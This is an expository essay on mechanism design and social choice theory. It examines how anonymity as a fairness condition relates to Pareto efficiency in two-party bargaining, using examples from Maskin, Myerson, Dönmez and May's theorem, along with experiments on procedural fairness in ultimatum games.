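# Anonymity as a fairness requirement in mechanisms, and its conflict with Pareto efficiency in two-party bargaining

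## Two-party bargaining, mechanisms and Pareto efficiency

Economists call a procedure for making joint decisions anonymous if swapping the participants' names changes nothing else. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Most people would want a divorce settlement or a partnership agreement to meet both conditions, but the two can be hard to combine. The central question is whether an anonymous procedure for two parties can always produce a Pareto efficient outcome.

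Social choice theory and mechanism design supply the tools for answering this question. Social choice theory studies how to get from individual preferences to a group decision. Mechanism design starts from a desired decision and looks for a procedure that would bring it about. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) calls the field the "engineering" side of economic theory.

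### What two people can agree on

Suppose Ann and Bob jointly own a vacant plot and must choose one use for it. Ann would most like a workshop, and Bob would most like an orchard. They could also build a garage or a shed. If they don't agree, the plot stays empty.

The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement. Either party can bring it about alone by refusing, while every other outcome needs the consent of both, an asymmetry that Kıbrıs (2008) stresses in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Theorists therefore usually require an agreement to be individually rational, meaning that neither party expects to do worse under it than by staying out.

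The numbers below measure how much Ann and Bob like each outcome.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop | 10 | 2 |
| Orchard | 2 | 10 |
| Garage | 5 | 5 |
| Shed | 4 | 1 |
| Empty plot (disagreement) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between workshop and orchard | 6 | 6 |

Ordinal preferences use only the order of the numbers. Ann ranks the workshop first, then the garage, the shed, the orchard and the empty plot. The two parties' rankings are enough to rule out the shed, since both prefer the workshop. We can also tell from them that no switch from the workshop, the orchard or the garage to another single use of the plot would benefit one party without hurting the other.

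The rankings do not determine how the garage compares with a coin toss between the workshop and the orchard. That comparison requires cardinal utilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern constructed from people's choices among lotteries. If Ann's workshop is assigned utility 10 and the empty plot 0, and she likes a garage for certain exactly as much as an even chance of each, then the garage has utility 5. With utilities constructed this way, the utility of any lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The coin toss therefore has utility 6 for each of them, and both prefer it to the garage. If the garage had utility 9 for each, their rankings of the five sure outcomes would be the same, but both would prefer the garage to the coin toss.

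Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, points out that if a cardinal utility function *u* describes a person's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. He sets the utility of no cooperation to zero for both parties, but the scale remains arbitrary. Ann's utilities could therefore all be tripled and still describe the same preferences. The coin toss would still beat the garage, now by 18 to 15 for her and 6 to 5 for Bob, but the two would no longer appear to do equally well. Since rescaling can change whether two people's utilities are equal, these numbers alone can't show that they do equally well, though they can still show which outcomes are efficient.

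The feasible set contains a point for every outcome, with Ann's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Lotteries fill in the straight lines between points, which makes the set convex (it has no dents or holes). The Pareto frontier is the set of Pareto efficient points. Here it is the line from the workshop at (10, 2) to the orchard at (2, 10), and the garage lies below it. Without lotteries, the frontier is only three points, the workshop, the orchard and the garage. Some theorems use a weaker test, under which an outcome fails only if some alternative would make *everyone* better off. *Implementation Theory*, a survey by Maskin and Sjöström (2002), distinguishes the two tests, and whether a result holds sometimes depends on which one is used.

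The same concepts apply when two parties bargain over an exchange or a division. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they swap the two, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, so keeping what they have is inefficient. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on the Union's goods during accession. In his simplest version, the Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, and both get zero if the talks collapse. Every treaty is then efficient, including the one that gives the candidate nothing and the one that gives it everything. Only a failure to agree, or a risk of one, is inefficient. Efficiency therefore does not favor one division over another, and anyone who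 cares about the division needs a further standard, such as anonymity.

### Rules and mechanisms

A social choice rule specifies which outcome or outcomes are desirable for each possible combination of preferences, but not how to reach them. For Ann and Bob, "build whatever Ann likes best" is such a rule. It is efficient if Ann has a single favourite, because any other outcome would be worse for her. "Leave the plot empty, whatever they want" is also a rule, and it is anonymous because swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences does not change the outcome. Efficiency and anonymity are therefore each easy to satisfy alone, but hard to satisfy together.

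A mechanism, or game form, is a procedure with a set of messages for each participant and a function that turns the messages they send into an outcome. With two participants, the outcome can be written as *g*(*m*₁, *m*₂), where *m*₁ is Ann's message and *m*₂ is Bob's. A message can be a ballot, a bid or a full report of one's preferences. A mechanism and the participants' actual preferences together form a game, which people with different preferences may play differently.

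If whoever runs the procedure knew everyone's preferences, there would be no need for a mechanism, since that person could look up the right outcome and order it. Maskin illustrates the trouble with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers. He calls them Alice and Bob; here Ann can take Alice's place. The consumers know which of two states of the world holds, and the authority does not. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

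| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, state 1 | gas | oil | coal | nuclear |
| Bob, state 1 | nuclear | oil | coal | gas |
| Ann, state 2 | nuclear | gas | coal | oil |
| Bob, state 2 | oil | gas | coal | nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers to get their first or second choice, so its social choice rule picks oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it simply asks both which state holds, follows their answer if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Ann prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore always tosses a coin and gets the wrong fuel half the time.

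Maskin's second mechanism does not ask about the state at all. Ann chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right, and the fuel follows from the pair:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Ann: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whichever row Ann picks, and Ann's best reply to Left is Top, which yields oil. In state 2, Ann does better with Bottom whichever column Bob picks, and Bob's best reply to Bottom is Right, which yields gas. The authority gets the outcome it wants in both states without learning which one holds.

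A mechanism *implements* a social choice rule when, in every state, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones the rule selects. A mechanism therefore fails if some of its equilibria lead to outcomes the rule doesn't select, even if others lead to outcomes it does. According to Maskin and Sjöström, no mechanism can implement a rule whose choice changes with the intensity of people's preferences while their rankings stay the same. Maximising the sum of utilities is one such rule.

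In the failed mechanism, exchanging the two reports never changes the result. The successful mechanism gives Ann and Bob different roles, and no relabelling of the four moves makes its table symmetric. One example is not enough to tell whether this difference is a coincidence.

### Predicting what people will do

Any claim about what a mechanism achieves depends on a prediction of how people will play it, and four predictions recur.

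A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium in state 1.

A dominant strategy is best for a participant whatever the others do, as Left is for Bob in state 1. Requiring dominant strategies is the most demanding of the four standards, but participants then need no beliefs about one another.

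Bayesian equilibrium applies when people have private information. Myerson (2007) credits the concept to John Harsanyi in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. Each person knows their own "type", such as how much a house is worth to them, and assigns probabilities to the others' types. In equilibrium, each type's strategy gives the best average result against the others' strategies.

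Subgame-perfect equilibrium, due to Reinhard Selten, applies to games played in stages. It requires strategies to be best responses at every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects to reach, which rules out empty threats. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) gives an example in which an elder brother has taken a toy and the younger threatens to complain to their parents, who would punish both. Giving the toy back is a Nash equilibrium if the elder believes the threat. It is not subgame perfect, because once the elder has refused, complaining would only make the younger brother worse off.

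### Efficiency before and after the facts are in

Where chance or private information plays a part, whether an outcome is efficient can depend on when it is judged. Ex ante efficiency is judged before chance moves and before anyone has private information, and ex post efficiency is judged afterwards. The garage is efficient ex post, since no single use of the plot is better for one of the two and no worse for the other. It is inefficient ex ante, because both prefer the coin toss. An outcome cannot be efficient ex ante but inefficient ex post. If a lottery gave the shed some chance, Ann and Bob would both gain by shifting that chance to the workshop.

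Private information widens the gap. In Myerson's example, a seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. Trade can benefit both in three of the four cases. A mediator could ask each person to report their value and recommend trade in exactly those three cases, at a price halfway between the two values. This plan looks fair and would capture every gain from trade if both people were honest, but it fails because a seller who values the object at $0 does better by lying. If he expects the buyer to be honest, telling the truth gets him $10 or $50 with equal probability, an average of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to the $100 buyer, at $90, and averages $45.

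Myerson then looks for the best plan that treats buyer and seller symmetrically, keeps both honest and leaves neither worse off for taking part. With probability 1/12, this plan has to call off a trade that both would have wanted, so it is inefficient ex post. Ex ante, each side expects a profit of about $16.67, and no plan that keeps people honest would give both of them more. Economists call such a plan incentive efficient, meaning efficient among the plans that people would actually follow. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six notions of efficiency. These differ in when they judge people's welfare, including an interim stage when each person knows only his or her own type, and in whether they take the incentive to lie into account.

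Symmetry does not cause the waste in this example. Myerson also describes a plan that plainly favours the seller, in which the parties trade at $90 if the buyer's value is $100 and otherwise do not trade. Neither party has a reason to lie under this plan, but a worthwhile trade still fails to happen a quarter of the time.

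## What anonymity requires of a rule, a mechanism and an equilibrium

Myerson's $90 plan clearly favors the seller, who expects to gain $25 while the buyer expects to gain $5. Judging closer cases requires a definition of anonymity. Economists call social choice rules, mechanisms and single equilibria "anonymous", and a procedure can be anonymous at one of these levels but not at another.

### Anonymous rules

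Write *R*₁ for Ann's preferences and *R*₂ for Bob's. When the two share one outcome, such as the use of their plot, a social choice rule *f* is anonymous if

*f*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = *f*(*R*₂, *R*₁)

for every pair of preferences. If the rule picks the workshop when Ann wants a workshop and Bob wants an orchard, it must also pick the workshop when Ann wants the orchard and Bob the workshop. Ann gets her way in one case and Bob in the other. An anonymous rule may therefore disappoint somebody, as long as the choice of whom to disappoint depends on preferences and not on names. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, use this definition for votes between two alternatives in which people may report how strongly they feel. With only two voters, they find, asking about strength of feeling gains nothing, because a majority rule that looks only at rankings already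 maximises expected welfare.

When each person gets their own share, anonymity requires that swapping the reports also swaps the shares. If *f*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = (*x*, *y*), with *x* going to Ann and *y* to Bob, then *f*(*R*₂, *R*₁) = (*y*, *x*). Kondo and Serizawa (2015), in *Notions of anonymity for object assignment*, treat this as the standard definition. If an anonymous rule gives Ann the house in a divorce, it must give Bob the house when their reports are swapped.

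Both conditions rule anything out only if the swapped preferences can occur. Maskin's energy authority faces two possible states, and Ann's preferences in either state differ from Bob's in the other. The authority's rule therefore cannot violate anonymity, so the fact that it satisfies anonymity is little evidence that it is impartial.

### Symmetric mechanisms and symmetric games

A mechanism is symmetric if both participants have the same messages available and swapping the messages leaves a common outcome unchanged, so that *g*(*m*₁, *m*₂) = *g*(*m*₂, *m*₁). If the outcome instead gives each participant a share, swapping the messages swaps the shares. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) stresses that the condition concerns only the procedure. The participants themselves can differ in any way.

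If a mechanism asks people for their preferences and they answer honestly, its outcome function is the social choice rule, so the mechanism is symmetric exactly when the rule is anonymous. In other cases, either property can hold without the other. Maskin's table of four fuels is not symmetric, although the rule it implements meets the anonymity condition. Conversely, *Symmetric mechanism design* (Azrieli and Jain, 2018) shows that symmetric mechanisms can implement many discriminatory rules. Requiring a fair mechanism still limits what can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. *Procedurally fair implementation under complete information* (Korpela, 2018) identifies rules that some mechanism can implement but no procedurally fair one can.

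The game that people with particular preferences end up playing may be less symmetric than the mechanism itself. Ham (2018), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, sorts games by how much symmetry they have. For two players who choose from the same list of strategies, his main classes reduce to these conditions, which must hold for every pair of strategies *a* and *b*:

| Class of game | Condition | Meaning |
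| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous | *u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₁(*b*, *a*) and *u*₂(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*b*, *a*) | Neither player cares who plays which strategy |
| Fully symmetric | *u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*b*, *a*) | Players who trade strategies trade payoffs |
| Fully anonymous | *u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*a*, *b*) = *u*₁(*b*, *a*) | Both players always get the same payoff, whoever plays what |

Two further classes matter only with three or more players. In a weakly anonymous game, players do not care which of their opponents plays what. This is always true when there is only one opponent. In a standard symmetric game, every player can take any other's position under some rearrangement that leaves the game the same, but other rearrangements may change it. Ham compares one such game to three players in a circle who don't mind all moving round one seat but do mind if their two neighbours swap places. With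 two players, standard and full symmetry are the same.

A symmetric mechanism with a common outcome always produces an anonymous game, since swapping the two players' messages leaves both payoffs unchanged. The game is fully symmetric only if both players value the possible outcomes identically. Anonymity in this sense is weak, because a game that pays Ann 10 and Bob nothing whatever they do is anonymous, even though anyone would prefer Ann's position.

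Some games look asymmetric only because of how people label the moves. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. Renaming heads and tails cannot make the game fully symmetric, because one player always wins what the other loses. But if the players trade places and one of them also reads heads as tails, they face the same game as before. Ham therefore recognises a wider class of symmetric games that allows such relabelling. Myerson's example of trade also needs relabelling, since a seller cannot simply take over a buyer's report. The natural relabelling matches a seller who values the object at $0 with a buyer who values it at $100, the two who gain most from trade, and changes a price of *p* to 100 − *p*. It leaves the plan with the halfway price unchanged, but turns the $90 plan into a plan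 to trade at $10, which favours the buyer.

### Equal opportunities in an equilibrium

Even in a symmetric mechanism, two people, Ann and Bob, may face different options in equilibrium. Dönmez (2024), in *Essays on Microeconomics*, describes these options with opportunity sets. Ann's opportunity set contains every outcome she could reach by changing her message while Bob's stays fixed, and Bob's set is defined the same way. An "anonymous Nash equilibrium" is a Nash equilibrium in which the two sets are the same.

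His example has three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a symmetric mechanism in which each person sends the message 1, 2 or 3:

| | Bob: 1 | Bob: 2 | Bob: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: 1** | *a* | *c* | *a* |
| **Ann: 2** | *c* | *c* | *a* |
| **Ann: 3** | *a* | *a* | *b* |

There are three possible states, and the planner wants a different outcome in each:

| | Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking | Desired outcome |
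| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | *b*, then *a*, then *c* | *a*, then *b*, then *c* | *a* |
| State 2 | *a* and *b* tied, then *c* | *c*, then *a* and *b* tied | *b* |
| State 3 | *c*, then *a*, then *b* | *c*, then *a*, then *b* | *c* |

In state 1, both sending 1 is an equilibrium. The outcome is *a*, and neither wants to switch to *c*, the only other outcome either could reach. Ann sending 3 and Bob sending 1 is also an equilibrium, and it again produces *a*. Now Ann could reach only *a* or *c* by changing her message, while Bob could reach *a* or *b*, and *b* is Ann's favourite. The mechanism's table is symmetric, so she has no complaint about the mechanism, but she may well envy Bob's position.

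In state 2, the outcome can also differ from the one the planner wants. If both send 3, they get *b*, as the planner wants, and each could reach *a* or *b* through their own choice of message. If Ann sends 3 and Bob sends 2, they get *a*, which is also an equilibrium. Ann could then get *c*, Bob's favourite, by changing her message, but Bob could not get it by changing his.

Dönmez defines anonymous implementation by counting only equilibria with equal opportunity sets. By that standard the table succeeds in all three states. By the ordinary standard it fails, because *a* is a Nash equilibrium outcome in state 2, where the planner wants *b*. He proves that every other mechanism fails the ordinary standard too. To meet it, a mechanism would need an equilibrium that produces *b* in state 2. Bob's opportunity set there can't contain *c*, or he would take it, so it contains either *b* alone or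 *a* and *b*. If it contains *b* alone, Ann has a message that forces *b*. She would send it in state 1, where *b* is her favourite but the planner wants *a*. If it contains *a* and *b*, Bob has a message that produces *a*. He is indifferent between the two and Ann likes nothing better than *a*, so *a* is also an equilibrium outcome in state 2.

Anonymity seems here to make more rules achievable, which is surprising for an extra requirement. The gain comes from ignoring the unwanted equilibria. Ann and Bob could still play 3 and 2 in state 2, since Bob can't do better by changing his own message and has no message for objecting. Equal opportunity is a convincing standard for judging an equilibrium, but using it to predict which equilibrium people will play needs a further argument.

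A mechanism can give people equal opportunity sets without being symmetric. Dönmez gives the example of doctors from different specialties treating one patient. They might reasonably want to face the same list of treatments when they agree on one, but it would be odd to give a surgeon and a psychiatrist identical moves throughout. Equal opportunity sets are still a demanding requirement, because both people must like the outcome best among the same set of options. If an outcome is Bob's least favourite, he would choose it only from a set that contains nothing else. Dönmez uses this to show that no mechanism can anonymously implement the full set of Pareto efficient outcomes for all possible preferences.

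*Anonymous implementation* (Barlo, Dalkıran and Dönmez, 2025) adds a milder condition, under which neither person may prefer anything in the other's opportunity set to the actual outcome. Equal sets guarantee this, since each person already has the best outcome in the common set. Unequal sets can also satisfy it. If Ann and Bob both liked *a* best, the messages 3 and 1 would still give them different options, but neither would prefer any of the other's options to the outcome. Barlo and colleagues prove that the two conditions make the same rules implementable when there are at least three people with ordinary rational preferences and no one person can veto what all the others want, so the result does not cover two people.

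### Conditions that resemble anonymity

*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) distinguishes anonymity, which requires a rule to treat people alike, from **neutrality**, which requires it to treat alternatives alike. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between a workshop and an orchard. "Choose the workshop unless both prefer the orchard" is anonymous but not neutral, because the workshop wins every disagreement. "Choose whatever Ann prefers" is neutral but not anonymous.

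**Equal treatment of equals** follows from anonymity when people get individual shares. If both report the same preferences *R* and get (*x*, *y*), swapping their reports changes nothing, but anonymity requires the swap to turn (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, *x*), so *x* = *y*. Chèze (2018), in *Don't cry to be the first! Symmetric fair division algorithms exist*, calls the condition "aristotelian", after a remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* about the quarrels that arise when equals get unequal shares. The converse is false, as both Chèze and Mennle and Seuken (2016), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, point out. For example, the rule "Split the money equally if the reports match, and otherwise give it all to Ann" treats equals equally but is not anonymous. When two people share a common outcome, the condition always holds, because people with the same preferences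 like that outcome equally well, even if one of them dictated it.

The implication causes trouble when the shares are indivisible. If two people want the same one of two objects, anonymity would require giving it to both. Kondo and Serizawa describe a rule for objects *a* and *b* that comes close to impartiality. If the two people prefer different objects, each gets their favourite. If they prefer the same one, person 1 gets *a* and person 2 gets *b*, so person 1 wins when both want *a* and person 2 wins when both want *b*. The rule is efficient and strategy-proof, and it satisfies a weaker anonymity condition that only applies when the two preferences differ. But its impartiality depends on how often each conflict arises. If *a* is a flat with a view and *b* is a flat facing a car park, person 1 will nearly always win. Kondo and Serizawa prove that no efficient rule can satisfy even the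 weaker condition when there are three or more people and as many objects as people.

**Envy-freeness** means that neither person prefers the other's share to their own. It implies equal treatment of equals, because if two people have the same preferences and neither prefers the other's share, they must find the shares equally good. Envy-freeness neither implies anonymity nor follows from it. For example, a rule that gives the whole plot to whoever reports the higher value for it, and splits it if they tie, is anonymous, but the loser envies the winner.

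**Equal utility** is a different requirement. In Chèze's setting of dividing a cake, a division is equitable if everyone values their own piece equally. These values can be compared only because Chèze sets the value of the whole cake at 1 for each person, a convention that fixes the scale Nash left open. Two people who each value their own piece at 0.3 have equal utility, but each would rather have the other's piece.

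**Non-dictatorship** follows from anonymity when everyone shares a common outcome. If Ann always got her favourite, swapping two preferences with different favourites would change the outcome, which anonymity forbids. The reverse fails, since the rule "Build Ann's favourite unless Bob ranks it last" is neither dictatorial nor anonymous. Anonymity is much the stronger condition, but weakened versions of it may not rule out a dictator. Kondo and Serizawa prove that with three or more people and as many objects, a rule can't be dictatorial if it is anonymous only for pairs of people in cases where everyone's preferences differ. Suppose person 1 always got their favourite, and take a case in which person 2 wants the same object but ranks the others differently. Person 2 goes without it, so if the two swapped preferences, person 1 would have to go without it, contradicting the assumption. The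 proof fails with two people and two objects, because anyone who shares person 1's favourite shares the whole ranking, and a dictatorial rule then satisfies the weakened condition.

Welfare economists use the word **anonymity** for a property of rankings of welfare distributions. A ranking is anonymous if permuting the welfare levels leaves a distribution equally good. For example, it ranks the workshop, with utilities (10, 2), as equal to the orchard, with (2, 10). This requires utilities to be comparable between people, since tripling Ann's scale gives (30, 2) and (6, 10), which are not permutations of each other. An anonymous rule needs no such comparison, because anonymity only restricts how the rule responds when people swap preferences. An anonymous ranking also does not guarantee an anonymous rule, since someone could rank the workshop and the orchard as equally good but always break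 the tie in Ann's favour.

### Five procedures

The table assumes that the cutter in divide-and-choose cuts honestly, that play of the ultimatum game is subgame perfect, and that bidders in the auction bid what the object is worth to them.

| Procedure | Symmetric mechanism | Anonymous result | Equal treatment of equals | No envy of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide-and-choose | No | No | Yes | Yes |
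| Ultimatum game | No | No | No | No |
| Coin toss for who decides a common outcome | Yes | Before the toss only | Yes | Does not apply |
| Fixed dictator over a common outcome | No | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| Sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the loser's bid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In divide-and-choose, one person cuts a cake in two and the other picks a piece. Suppose the left half of a long cake is chocolate and the right half is vanilla. Ann likes both flavours equally and Bob cares only for chocolate. If Ann cuts, she cuts in the middle and Bob takes all the chocolate, so she gets half of the cake's value to her and he gets all of its value to him. If Bob cuts, he cuts a quarter of the way along, which halves the chocolate. Ann takes the long piece, worth three quarters to her, and he gets half. Neither envies the other's piece in either case, but each would rather choose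 than cut. An honest cutter can never get more than half, as *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (2017) observes, but the chooser can. If Ann cuts and knows Bob's tastes, the advantage reverses, because she can cut just past the quarter mark, let him take the short end with slightly over half the chocolate, and keep nearly three quarters of the cake.

*Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (2019) notes that most cake-cutting procedures are asymmetric in this way, and mentions choosing the cutter at random as one remedy. Chèze wants a procedure without chance, so that no player can feel unlucky. He runs an envy-free procedure once for each possible order of the players, then selects one of the resulting divisions by a test that ignores names. The test favours the fewest cuts and breaks ties by the smallest leftmost piece. For Ann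 and Bob it selects the cut at the quarter mark, whoever goes first, so she gets three quarters of the cake by her own valuation and he gets half by his. But the outcome still depends on the direction of the cake. If the same cake lay the other way round, the test would select the middle cut, and Bob would get all the chocolate.

In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes a division of $10 and Bob accepts or refuses it. If he refuses, both get nothing. Both want only money, so their preferences are the same, and in a subgame-perfect equilibrium Ann keeps all or nearly all of it. An equal split is a Nash equilibrium outcome if Ann believes that Bob would refuse anything less, but his threat, like the younger brother's in Gul's story, is not credible because carrying it out would leave him worse off. Whether the outcome treats equals equally therefore depends on which equilibrium we predict, but the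 mechanism is asymmetric in either case because only Ann can propose.

Tossing a coin to decide who chooses is symmetric if the toss counts as part of the procedure. Swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences then leaves the lottery over outcomes unchanged, so the rule is anonymous ex ante. Once the coin has landed, one of them is a dictator, and the ex post result is what a fixed dictatorship would have produced. A fixed dictatorship passes the test of equal treatment only because any rule passes it when both people share a single outcome. The difference in power appears in their opportunity sets, since the dictator can reach every outcome and the other person can reach only the one the dictator has chosen.

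In the auction, suppose Ann values an object at $10 and Bob values it at $6. Ann wins, pays $6 and gains $4. Bob gains nothing, but he does not envy her, because he would gain nothing by buying the object at $6. If they swapped values, their results would also swap. But they do not have equal opportunities in Dönmez's sense, if we extend it from common outcomes to individual shares, because Ann can buy the object for Bob's bid of $6, while Bob would have to pay Ann's bid of $10. Neither would gain by switching to the other's terms, so the auction meets the no-envy condition of Barlo and colleagues but not the stricter equal-opportunity condition.

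## Why anonymity is taken as a mark of fairness

A definition of anonymity does not explain why a fair procedure should be anonymous. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, note that economists have left the condition largely unquestioned since the 1950s. The simplest argument for it runs as follows:

1. A person's name is not a reason to treat them better or worse than somebody else.
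2. A fair rule treats people differently only when there is a reason to.
3. Therefore a fair rule does not depend on names.

A name looks like a reason only when it stands for some other fact about the person. "Ann should have the piano" may be good advice if Ann is the one who plays, but then the reason is her playing, and Bob should have the piano if he is the pianist.

The claim that differences in treatment need reasons is more contentious, because people often toss a coin when they have no reason to prefer either side, and a coin landing heads is not a reason for Ann to win. Coin tosses are consistent with the claim if it applies to the rule rather than to each result, because the rule "toss a coin" treats Ann and Bob alike and chance produces the difference between them.

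Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion is weaker than anonymity as economists define it. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a committee whose chair decides alone, and the committee votes only if the chair is indifferent. This rule names nobody, and a university could adopt it before knowing who will be chair, but it is not anonymous because the result can change if the chair and another member swap preferences.

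Getting from "no names" to formal anonymity requires a further premise, that the participants differ in no relevant way except in what they report. The subscripts in *f*(*R*₁, *R*₂) stand for more than names. When the two preferences are swapped, Ann's needs, her past work on the plot and her legal title to it all stay with subscript 1. I expect critics to attack this premise, since the other two are hard to deny.

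Anonymity is also convenient. Anyone can check whether a mechanism is symmetric by reading its rules, without knowing what the participants want or predicting how they will play. The check covers only the mechanism, and some symmetric auctions still discriminate. Anonymity also requires no comparison between Ann's welfare and Bob's. (Nash defended his own symmetry axiom on a different ground, that it expresses the bargainers' equal skill.)

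People with rival theories of fairness can also accept anonymity. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, and an egalitarian, who looks first to the worst-off, will both choose rules that don't depend on anyone's name. They can agree on anonymity because it is a weak requirement. It excludes the rule "do whatever Ann wants" but allows "leave the plot empty, whatever they want".

### May's theorem

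Anonymity has much stronger implications when combined with other conditions. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only anonymous, neutral and positively responsive rule for votes between two alternatives, where voters may be indifferent and the result may be a tie. Neutrality here means that if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too. Positive responsiveness means that if an alternative wins or ties, and then somebody shifts towards it while nobody shifts away, it wins.

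The proof is short for two voters. Suppose Ann votes for the workshop and Bob for the orchard. If both reverse their votes, neutrality requires the result to reverse. But reversing these two votes is the same as swapping them, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. If both are indifferent, reversing their votes changes nothing, so neutrality again requires a tie. From that tie, positive responsiveness requires the workshop to win if Ann comes to favour it, whether Bob stays indifferent or joins her, so the rule is majority rule.

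Without anonymity, one possible rule is that Ann decides, and Bob decides if she is indifferent. This rule is neutral and positively responsive, and it produces a tie only when both are indifferent. Requiring anonymity removes Ann's privilege but leaves the two without a decision whenever they disagree.

According to Bartholdi and colleagues, May remarked that his condition might be called anonymity, though it was more usually called equality. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* also links anonymity to voting equality among citizens, one of the political theorist Robert Dahl's criteria for democratic decision-making.

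Bartholdi and colleagues argue that equality requires less than anonymity. Suppose nine voters live in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, B carries the last two counties and wins. The rule is not anonymous, yet no voter has a special role, because the counties are interchangeable and so are the voters within each. The paper calls a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place and leaves the result the same however people vote, a condition that a dictatorship fails.

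The objection to treating anonymity as the only kind of equality is a good one for large electorates, but it does not apply to two bargainers. With two people, the only way to put Ann in Bob's place is to swap them, so a two-person rule is equitable exactly when it is anonymous.

### Fair procedures and fair results

As Dönmez explains, Korpela distinguishes procedural fairness, which concerns how people reach a decision, from end-state fairness, which concerns the result. A coin toss for an indivisible object is fair as a procedure, but it leaves one person with nothing. Divide-and-choose has a fair result, because neither person envies the other, but its procedure gives them unequal roles. A mechanism can also be fair in both ways. Hagiwara (2019) designed a simple, procedurally fair mechanism for dividing resources among three or more people, which implements the envy-free divisions in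 Nash equilibrium.

One reason to care about the procedure, and not only the result, is that sometimes nobody chooses the result. Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, imagine two school-leavers with similar skills, Joe and Jane, who train for different careers that seem about equally promising. Technology and tastes then change, and Jane earns more. Sugden and Wang call this unfortunate but not unfair in the way that discrimination would be. On their account, procedural fairness consists of rules that treat everyone symmetrically. They distinguish this from equality of expected payoffs, which is a property of a game's outcomes, even when calculated beforehand.

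*Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) used small ultimatum games to test whether people accept unequal results from even-handed procedures. *Other-Regarding Preferences* (Cooper and Kagel, 2013) describes the games in detail. In each of the three games, the proposer chose from a short list of divisions, and the responder, who could accept or refuse, said in advance how they would answer each possible proposal. Different people played each game. Amounts are in pesetas, with the proposer's share first.

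| Game | Proposals available | Refusals of (1800, 200) | Refusals of the added option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (200, 1800) or (1800, 200) | 6% | No added option |
| 2 | The same, plus (1000, 1000) | 41% | None |
| 3 | The same as game 1, plus an even chance of either division | 41% | 1 of 32 |

Almost nobody refused the lottery, which is unsurprising because it was worth 1000 pesetas on average to the responder. The 41% refusal rate in game 3 is more informative. Responders refused the greedy proposal as often when the proposer had passed over a fair lottery as when the proposer had passed over an equal split. When neither alternative was available, they mostly accepted the greedy proposal.

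Responders in game 3 accepted or refused the lottery before knowing its outcome, so the game does not show whether people accept the result after they lose. In a second experiment that bears on this question, Bolton and colleagues had a random draw make the offer. People accepted a lopsided result more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. A wish to punish a greedy proposer cannot explain the difference, because no proposer chose the offer.

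Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) varied each player's chance of becoming the proposer in an ultimatum game over 20 rounds. Giving a player a 1% chance led to significantly lower offers and higher acceptance rates than giving no chance. An anonymous procedure would give both players an equal chance, so people may accept inequality even when the procedure is far from anonymous.

Consent to a biased procedure seems to matter less than one might expect. *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness* (Oechssler 2025) reports a registered experiment on a lottery that gave £10 to one player with probability 3/4 and to the other with probability 1/4. Either player could then reject the result, leaving both with £1. The team expected disadvantaged players to reject a loss less often if they had agreed to the biased lottery than if the experimenters had assigned it. The first comparison found no significant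 difference, and neither did later ones that made the agreement more explicit and then cut the payment after a rejection to zero. The planned sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

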